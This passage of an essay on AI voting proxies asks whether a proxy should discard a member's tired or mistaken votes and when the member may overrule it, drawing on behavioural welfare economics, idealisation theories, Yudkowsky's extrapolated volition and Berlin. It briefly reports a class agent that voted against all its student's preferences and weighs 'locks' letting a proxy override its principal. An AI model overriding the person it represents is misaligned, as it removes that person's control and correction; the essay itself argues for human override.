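Economists who use people's choices to judge their welfare face the same problem as a proxy's builder when those choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Ana has voted both for and against closing the courtyard, so this rule ranks neither option above the other. Discarding either vote would produce a ranking, so the grounds for discarding one matter.

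The main ground they propose for calling a choice a mistake is evidence, apart from the choice itself, that the person misperceived the options. In their example, a man chooses one option when he hears both described aloud, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark or the man is blind, the first choice is the better guide. People can also misperceive options by overlooking some of them, forgetting relevant facts or wrongly forecasting the consequences. Evidence of this might come from brain scans, a short test of what the person knew, or the person's own statement that they had missed something.

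Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made under sound ones. They compare such mistakes to those of American visitors in Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be hit.

Hunger alone does not make a choice suspect in this framework. A meal is worth more when the person eating it is hungry, so hunger is part of what the person is choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating conditions of the experience from conditions of the choice. In the office snack experiment, workers chose a snack a week before it was delivered, so their hunger at delivery was a condition of the experience and their hunger when choosing was a condition of the choice. Ana's exhaustion is relevant in both ways. Her exhaustion while living under the courtyard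 rule is part of what she is voting on. Her exhaustion while filling in the ballot is a condition of the choice, and it is a reason to look for a mistake but does not show that she made one.

A proxy could also follow what a person usually chooses and ignore the exceptions. But unusual conditions may be an especially good time to decide, since people may understand a need best when it is immediate. Ana's night-shift weeks are rarer than her rested ones, but they may be the better time to judge noise.

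### A missed clause and an exaggerated risk

When Ana skims past the clause that locks the laundry room, her vote meets the test for discarding because she thinks she is choosing both quiet evenings and an open laundry room, a combination the ballot doesn't offer. Asking her about the rule right after she votes would reveal the misunderstanding. If the rule has no such clause and she has read it correctly, the test gives no reason to discard her vote, however tired she is.

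Showing her the clause on Thursday, while she is still tired, would help test whether it changes her vote. Her Sunday vote is less useful for this, because on Sunday she was both better informed and better rested.

Fear can affect either a person's estimate of a risk or how much they mind it. Suppose a cooperative votes on whether to hire a night guard, who would halve the risk of burglary and cost each member €60 a year. The real risk is 1 in 200 a year, but a member who has just heard about a break-in next door puts it at 1 in 5. At his estimate, the guard removes a 1 in 10 chance of a burglary, so the fee is worth paying if avoiding one is worth more than €600 to him. At the real risk, the guard removes only a 1 in 400 chance, so avoiding a burglary must be worth more than €24,000. If avoiding one is worth €5,000 to him, his "yes" depends on a wrong estimate and the builder has grounds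 to discard it.

Another frightened member may know the real risk and understand her options, and vote for the guard because she can no longer bear the thought of a stranger in her bedroom. She may want the guard partly for relief from the fear itself, which the calculation leaves out.

Bernheim and Rangel discuss a harder case, an anxiety attack that is both terrifying and mentally paralysing. They say one should predict what someone whose mind was working properly would choose if they felt the same terror, and that it would be wrong to substitute the choices of a healthy person who feels none. By that standard, the right stand-in for an exhausted Ana is a clear-headed person who feels as she does during a week of night shifts. On Sunday Ana is clear-headed but doesn't feel that way, so her Sunday vote is an imperfect substitute.

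Calm votes can fail the test too. The cooperative member who voted on a forty-page budget after reading only its title was well rested, and someone who thinks burglaries never happen may be well rested too. A builder who checks only strained votes for errors will find errors only in those votes, which will bias the proxy towards the person's calm decisions.

Bernheim and Rangel would let analysts treat a choice as provisionally suspect without hard evidence if reasonable people agree that the conditions were bad for taking in information. A proxy's builder could use this loophole to discard every vote the person cast after midnight. As a safeguard, Bernheim and Rangel would let anyone who disagrees check whether restoring the suspect choices changes the conclusions. A proxy could run the same check and consult the person on any issue where restoring those choices would change its vote.

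### The rational agent inside the person

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise the wider project of working out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error. They argue that economists who "purify" preferences in this way treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. These economists attribute faults of attention, memory and self-control to the shell and try to recover what the agent inside wanted. But nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or why it should have a consistent preference on every question.

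In one experiment, students who received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. This difference doesn't show that either price is a mistake, even though it looks irrational. Infante and colleagues make the same point about office workers choosing between chocolate and an apple. The time of day was a poor reason to pick chocolate, but that doesn't mean the apple was the rational choice.

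In their main thought experiment, Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cream cake in a cafeteria when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. SuperReasoner is Joe with unlimited information, attention, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly what cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. But if nothing in Joe's values determines how to weigh health against enjoyment, greater intelligence won't either, and SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues can find no principle of sound reasoning that he would break by taking it. So removing every error from Joe's reasoning might leave his choice just as dependent on the display. In the same way, Ana might make no errors and still vote differently on Sunday and Thursday, because nothing she values determines how to weigh quiet against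 her neighbours' evenings outdoors.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to his critics that purifying someone's preferences doesn't require assuming an inner rational agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets each one. Those facts are enough, he argued, to conclude that she would choose fruit if she were fully rational. *'On the Econ within'* (2016), his critics' answer, acknowledges that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked. His example is persuasive because the woman's other attitudes all favour avoiding binges. It would be less persuasive if she also thought, but only when craving sugar, that a life without binges was joyless.

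*On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework withstands Sugden's criticism, and Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) replies to Sugden directly. Sugden maintains that most behavioural economics that makes recommendations assumes an inner rational agent that has no basis in psychology.

Bernheim and Rangel's test is less open to this charge than most because it doesn't require a preference on every question. Where sound choices still conflict, it leaves the options unranked. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some choices are mistakes, as when people faced with complicated tariffs pay more than they need to for identical energy. The cheaper tariff is plainly better in that case, but there is no similar way to rank quiet evenings against a laundry room. What the ballot said is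 a matter of fact, though, and Ana can read the clause and reconsider while she is still exhausted, without anyone having to assume a hidden rational agent inside her. A builder does make that assumption by supposing that the real Ana disagrees with everything she says when tired.

### A better-informed self

Some philosophers go further and ask what a person would want if they knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly, an approach called idealisation. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. An idealised Lonnie, who fully understands his body and situation, would want the real one to drink clear fluids. For Railton, what is good for a person is what this better-informed self would want the actual self to want. The idealised self advises the actual self rather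 than choosing for itself, just as a chess master might play a risky opening but recommend a safer one to a beginner.

David Sobel doubts that a fully informed adviser could exist. He argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the adviser would have to know what each possible life is like to live in order to compare them, and that some lives can't be experienced fully by someone who knows the others. Someone who has lived in a modern city can't experience Amish life the way a person who has never known anything else does. The adviser could perhaps live each life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end, but it is hard to say whose judgement would result. Sobel also suggests that the adviser might regard ordinary human life as we regard life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

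Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that information affects people differently depending on their character. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about a dangerous career and respond in opposite ways. To appreciate every possible life, an adviser would have to adopt viewpoints that no single personality could hold. The person being advised might then see no reason to accept the advice.

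These objections are strong against requiring full information, but Lonnie needs only one fact, and learning it wouldn't make him a different person. Ana has lived through both rested weeks and night shifts, so she can compare them from her own experience. It would be much harder for a proxy to predict what she would think about prison sentences after experiencing life as a prisoner, a guard and a victim of crime.

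### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applies a similar idea to AI. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides on box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. He extends this to what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had "grown up farther together". A very powerful AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and would start by checking whether people would want a different procedure.

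The extended version goes beyond Railton's adviser because it changes people's characters and relationships as well as their knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed it for a superintelligence acting for all of humanity, and he said in the essay that his thinking had already moved on. But his measure of "distance" is useful for a proxy. A volition is a short distance away if the person would readily agree with it once someone explained it, a medium distance if agreement would take long education and argument, and a long distance if the present person would find it incomprehensible. Ana's likely reaction to the laundry clause is a short distance away, while her views after two years of studying housing policy are at least a medium distance away.

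When the idealised person is very different from the actual one, there may be no single answer to predict. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want in an AI's code. Fred would need years of education first, the different people he could become would probably write different code, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those people. An online post, *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. Rosati's worry about authority applies to both examples.

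Yudkowsky warned people not to extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. He wrote that people predict one another too unreliably and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. In his view, a friend who has heard the argument and still disagrees should have the final say. He thought a superintelligence would need different precautions, because explaining why a wish was fatal and then granting it anyway would not help. A voting proxy is more like a human friend than a superintelligence, since its predictions are also unreliable and it can usually ask the person it represents.

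He also thought a distant self should have more power to stop an action than to order one. A proxy built on that principle might withhold a vote it predicted Ana would regret, but it would need much stronger grounds to cast the opposite vote.

### Removing an error without inventing a better voter

Correcting a small error may seem to commit a builder to idealisation. If the builder discards Ana's vote because she would have voted differently had she known about the clause, it seems the builder should also ask how she would vote if she knew every relevant fact, and then if she reasoned better or were kinder.

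But the builder can discard Ana's vote without knowing how she would otherwise have voted. She answered a different question from the one on the ballot, so her vote is poor evidence of her view on the actual question. Similarly, a polling company can drop the answers to a misprinted question without committing itself to predicting what its respondents would think after a university course on the subject.

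The two steps also require different evidence. A builder needs the text of the rule and some sign that Ana didn't take it in to discard the vote. The builder has to decide which changes would improve Ana, and in what order she would learn things, to predict how a better Ana would vote, since her conclusions may depend on that order. Nobody could check the prediction, because the better Ana never votes. The language models that voted as trustees for fictional Americans had the same problem.

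After discarding a vote, the proxy can show Ana the clause she missed and ask again. If it can't reach her, it can rely on her other votes or abstain. Her missing the clause doesn't justify the further decision to vote as an imagined better Ana would.

The boundary between the two steps isn't always sharp. Burglary rates are on record, but neighbours may disagree about whether closing the courtyard would only move the noise to the street. Bernheim and Rangel count wrong forecasts as faulty processing, so a builder who was sure of the answer could treat one side of an ordinary political dispute as mistaken. To prevent this, something should count as an error only if someone who doesn't know how the person voted can identify it and the person accepts the correction, whatever state they are in. Acceptance alone is not enough, because some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices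 to fit a bad rule as readily as a good one. On Thursday night, an exhausted Ana would probably agree that she had missed the laundry clause, but she would be much less likely to agree that she minds the noise too much.

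## Political fairness and the right to overrule the proxy

Someone has to decide which of Ana's votes count as tired, and that gives them some power over how the proxy represents her. Even if rested votes were better evidence of what she wants, it would still matter who filters the votes, whether the filter treats her neighbours equally, and whether she can stop the proxy when she disagrees with it.

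### Berlin and the higher self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described how an appeal to freedom can come to justify coercion. He distinguished negative liberty, which is the absence of interference by others, from positive liberty, which is being one's own master. The idea of self-mastery suggests that a person has two selves, one that commands and one that needs discipline. People then identify the commanding, or "higher", self with reason and the other with impulse and passion. A ruler can then claim to know what people's higher selves want, and force them to do things they resist while telling them they chose to.

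Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good, or for a goal such as public health, is sometimes justified. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to go further and claim that people are already choosing whatever they would choose if they were wiser.

A proxy could impersonate someone more literally than this. If Ana says yes on Thursday and her proxy votes no, the cooperative's minutes will show that Ana voted no. When Burke defied his constituents, he voted under his own name, so they knew whom to blame. A cooperative that let proxies overrule members could at least record those votes as the proxy's own. If members then refused to count those votes, that would be good evidence that they had never accepted letting proxies overrule them.

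The best reply to Berlin is that Ana's Sunday vote was a real choice, and she may have asked the proxy to follow it. The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* points out that Berlin's charge was historical. He thought people had abused positive liberty more often than negative liberty, but he called positive liberty a valid goal and did not claim that it must lead to oppression. A person who tells a proxy to ignore her midnight votes is governing herself, at least while she can withdraw the instruction.

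This reply is much weaker if someone else defines "calm". Berlin warned that if people manipulate the definition of a person enough, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes". Suppose the cooperative's software treats hostile language as a sign of strain. The members whom the courtyard keeps awake write most of the angry messages, so the filter discards more of their votes than of the votes from members who sleep at the back of the building. The proxies then lean towards leaving the courtyard open, although nobody intended this. In *Communication and the Other* (1996), the political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that people in public debate wrongly take a calm manner for objectivity, which puts angry or visibly hurt speakers at a disadvantage.

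*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for someone from portraying them as something. Ana's proxy acts for her when it votes. Labelling her night-shift votes as lapses also portrays her as someone who opposes the courtyard rule and occasionally slips. Ana and her neighbours might come to see her that way.

Ana should therefore control the labels. An online post, *AI that represents you can’t be neutral*, argues that only the person an AI represents can verify its interpretation of them. Ana should check the labels both when rested and when tired. If she leaves the labelling to others, they should define calm before they know what the next ballot is about, and apply that definition without seeing how anyone voted.

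The same safeguard would help with more ambitious systems. Fulay and colleagues describe shareholder representatives that might one day vote as investors would with more time and knowledge, and they suggest showing these predicted decisions to the investors for validation. This largely answers Berlin's objection if investors read the prediction and agree, because they have then made their own decision, but not if they never open the message.

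### Unequal access to calm

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, write that town halls and public hearings favour people with time and confidence, and exclude shift workers and working parents, among others. A proxy could vote on behalf of people who can't attend. But if it learned only from decisions people made when rested, it would have the least data on the people who most needed it, because they are rested less often.

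Suppose Ana and a retired neighbour have each voted 29 times on small proposals to keep the laundry room open longer, and each backs such proposals 70 per cent of the time when rested. The filter leaves nine of Ana's votes and 27 of the neighbour's. Even if every vote is independent, there is about a 10 per cent chance that most of Ana's nine votes went against longer hours, compared with 1.4 per cent for the neighbour's 27. A proxy that followed the majority of each person's remaining votes would therefore be about seven times as likely to misrepresent Ana as the neighbour. With less data on Ana, it would also rely more on the model's defaults.

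Keeping Ana's 20 tired votes could help or hurt her proxy's accuracy. If she backs longer hours 60 per cent of the time when tired, the chance that her full record points against them is about 7 per cent, so the filter makes her proxy less accurate. If she backs them only 40 per cent of the time when tired, the chance is about 53 per cent, so the full record often conflicts with her rested view.

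A serious argument for the filter is that, without it, the effects of hardship may become part of a person's political voice. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in long-term deprivation often limit their desires to what seems possible. An exhausted tenant may also vote for whatever ends the meeting soonest. A proxy that copied those votes would keep making small demands on her behalf even after she moved to a daytime job. If many tenants voted this way, the conditions that exhausted them would be less likely to change.

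But tired votes can also reflect real needs, as with the people who preferred to get money sooner when they were waiting for payday. Discarding such votes could make a poor member's proxy resemble a richer neighbour's. Filtering the effects of hardship out of Ana's proxy is an improvement only if the proxy still represents her interest in ending that hardship.

Wider use of proxies might still make politics fairer. In the AI Frontiers excerpt, Schneier and Sanders note that turnout is often lower among less affluent groups, and hope that equal access to proxies would lower the barriers to participation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. In the model, influence was more equal and minorities got what they wanted more often when artificial delegates that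 had learned participants' voting behaviour replaced absent voters. These results depend on the delegates having learned the absent voters' behaviour. Poor sleepers vote less, so even an unfiltered record may contain little about them.

Giving people more opportunities to make considered decisions is fairer than filtering. Deliberative polls already pay participants, and a cooperative could pay Ana to spend two hours going over the budget with an interviewer, at a time she chooses. The interview shouldn't be rushed, because, as Enríquez and colleagues argue, deliberation loses much of its value when organisers compress it. All the members would then share the expense of making up for Ana's lack of time, whereas filtering would leave her with a less accurate proxy.

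### The privacy cost of measuring strain

To filter votes by the principal's physical or mental state, a proxy needs data about that state. It could use a sleep tracker, a work rota, a bank balance or changes in typing speed. Combined with a voting record, these data would show when Ana was ill, short of money or drinking, and what she thought about politics at the time. European data protection law gives special protection to health data and political opinions, and the combined record would contain both. Anyone who obtained it could schedule a contested vote for the week when night staff are most exhausted, or send them alarming messages then.

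The monitoring would also reveal more about some members than others. A retired neighbour's tracker might show little except regular sleep, while Ana's would show her shifts, her interrupted sleep and perhaps her health. If she refused to wear one, the builder would have to keep all her votes or treat the unlabelled ones as suspect, and the second choice would penalise her for wanting privacy.

Less intrusive methods would probably work as well. Ana could tap once to mark that she was tired when she voted, and keep that label on her own phone. Better still, the app could ask everyone about the laundry clause after they vote, so nobody would need to know how they slept.

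### What a hungry voter knows

A person who has gone without food may notice things about food policy that a well-fed voter overlooks. If a council is choosing between supermarket vouchers and a food bank that opens on weekday mornings, someone who has queued for three hours and then missed a shift knows that using the food bank can mean missing work, which may not be in the briefing papers. She may also remember what it was like to have nothing left to feed her children.

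Feminist philosophers have developed this idea furthest. In *Love and Knowledge* (1989), Alison Jaggar discussed "outlaw emotions", such as the anger of someone whom everyone expects to be grateful. Such emotions can be the first sign that an arrangement is unjust, before the person can explain why. If a filter removed the person's angry votes, the proxy might lose that sign.

However, these philosophers did not claim that suffering makes people right. In *The Feminist Standpoint* (1983), Nancy Hartsock argued that women's position in society can reveal power relations that men's position hides, but that people must achieve a standpoint through analysis and political struggle, usually with others in the same position. By that account, a hungry night gives someone experience to think about afterwards. This supports the main reply to the argument from strain, that experience can inform a considered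 decision without replacing it. The woman who queued at the food bank can eat, sleep, compare notes with others from the queue and then vote.

But an office worker who skips breakfast learns very little about the food bank from being hungry, and the extra support for welfare in the blood-sugar experiment may not have come from any insight into poverty.

The reply depends on people remembering strain well enough to use the memory later. In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people to judge interrogation by exposure to cold. Those with an arm in ice water judged it more harshly than those with an arm in lukewarm water. People who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier judged it much as the lukewarm group did. This suggests that the feeling of a bad state can fade within minutes, even when people remember being in it. It doesn't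 show which group was right, because pain may make people overestimate how bad the cold is as well as help them understand it.

A proxy could help by keeping notes. *Votiverse* (Macrini, 2026), a design for a voting platform, separates "sensing", or reporting what is happening, from "deciding", or judging what to do about it. Sensing, such as reporting whether the neighbourhood is safer, needs no expertise. On a night shift, Ana could record that the noise woke her at noon and at two, and that she was in tears by evening. The proxy would show her the notes on Sunday before she voted.

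The notes would preserve facts better than feelings. A note saying "I can't take another week of this" may look exaggerated to Ana once she has slept, as it would to a neighbour. So her Thursday vote is still useful evidence of how much the noise mattered to her, and the proxy should keep it alongside the notes.

### When Ana overrules her proxy

So far the question has been what a proxy should learn from. The conflict is sharper when Ana is awake, exhausted and telling the proxy to do something else.

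The courtyard vote is routine, and in this version it stays open for another week. Ana's proxy has voted no, and on Thursday night she tells it to vote yes. A second vote is an emergency. The boiler fails on a January evening, and members have 40 minutes to approve a repair costing each of them €900. If they don't, the building will have no heating for four days. Her proxy is about to vote yes, but Ana, frightened about money, tells it to vote no.

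| Rule | Boiler vote | Courtyard vote | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate obedience | Her "no" counts at once | Her "yes" counts, and she can change it for a week | Ana and her neighbours, as when any tired member votes in person |
| Short delay with confirmation | Voting may close before she confirms | She has time to reread the rule | Ana, who must respond twice, and everyone if the boiler vote has to wait for her |
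| Lock she agreed to earlier | Proxy votes yes against her instruction | Proxy votes no against her instruction | Ana, who can't correct it, and neighbours bound by a vote she opposed |

Macrini's platform follows the first rule. A member can withdraw a delegation at any time before voting closes, and a direct vote always overrides it, so the delegate's vote counts only when the member doesn't vote. The delegates there are people, but the rule would suit an AI proxy just as well.

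The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) shaped the modern debate, gave representatives more freedom than this. According to an abstract of her chapter *Political Representation*, they should act in people's interests while responding to their wishes, and should be neither independent experts nor agents who merely carry out orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* says that she wanted to protect the autonomy of both the representative and the represented, but never adequately explained how to identify people's objective interests. There is little reason to think that a voting program has autonomy to protect, so a proxy should have less freedom to overrule Ana than a human representative would. Her objective interests also can't justify overruling her if nobody can say how to identify them.

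The main danger of immediate obedience is that Ana may have made a mistake or be acting under pressure from someone else. Letting people change their votes removes much of this danger. Estonia lets online voters vote again and counts only the last vote, partly so that anyone who voted under pressure can undo it later. Revoting doesn't help with the boiler, because the 40 minutes will be over before Ana has slept.

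A delay seems well suited to the courtyard vote, but if her silence restores the proxy's earlier vote, people too tired to respond can't overrule it, and hardly any of Low and colleagues' users ever revised an opinion. The proxy should instead record her "yes" at once, then show her the laundry clause on Sunday and ask whether she wants to keep her vote. If she never replies, her own last instruction stands. The proxy should do this for every member who reverses a vote, so that it doesn't need to know who is tired. For the boiler, it can show the price and the four days without heat on the screen where she votes, which takes her a few seconds to read.

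Ana's best argument for a lock is that she knows herself. She may have panicked about money before, regretted it each time, and asked the proxy on a Sunday to ignore her during night shifts. But a psychiatric contract of this kind involves a doctor, a judge and a risk of serious harm, while a voting app might offer only a settings page. She also may not have considered that her boiler could break when she made the request.

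A lock also makes the proxy's own mistakes final. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which 30 students trained agents to vote on shareholder proposals. On ten test proposals, the agents matched their students' answers 62 per cent of the time on average, though two matched all ten. In a simulated legislature the following week, students could watch their agents but not edit, redirect or veto their decisions. One agent voted against all of its student's preferences, and she couldn't work out why from its log. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. A better model might make fewer mistakes, but she still couldn't have stopped them.

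Suppose a proxy matches Ana's considered view 62 per cent of the time, the rate at which those agents matched their students' answers, and her tired instructions match it 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the proxy is right in only 29 per cent of the cases where the two disagree. (The proxy is right and Ana wrong in 0.62 × 0.2 = 12.4 per cent of votes, and the reverse is true in 0.38 × 0.8 = 30.4 per cent.) If the proxy is right 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 69 per cent. A lock would then produce the vote she would make on reflection in most conflicts, but in the other 31 per cent it would override her when she was right, and she would have no way to correct it.

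A narrower lock would keep most of the benefit. Ana could tell the proxy on Sunday not to act on messages she sends during night shifts, while retaining the right to open the ballot and vote herself. Voting directly has to be quick and easy, because a form that takes 20 minutes to find would stop her from voting on the boiler.

The boiler vote also affects Ana's neighbours, some of whom may be old or ill, and they would suffer much of the harm if a frightened "no" decided it. That is a reason to have an emergency rule, such as letting an elected officer order urgent repairs up to a fixed sum and answer to the members afterwards. But the risk to her neighbours doesn't justify overriding Ana in particular, since other members may be just as frightened and are voting without a proxy.

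Overruling one vote shouldn't automatically change later ones. On Low and colleagues' platform, editing an opinion affects one deliberation, while editing the agent's memory changes its behaviour in all of them. If Ana types "stop siding with the noisy neighbours" at midnight, the proxy should change the courtyard vote immediately. It should ask her what she meant before applying that sentence to next year's budget.
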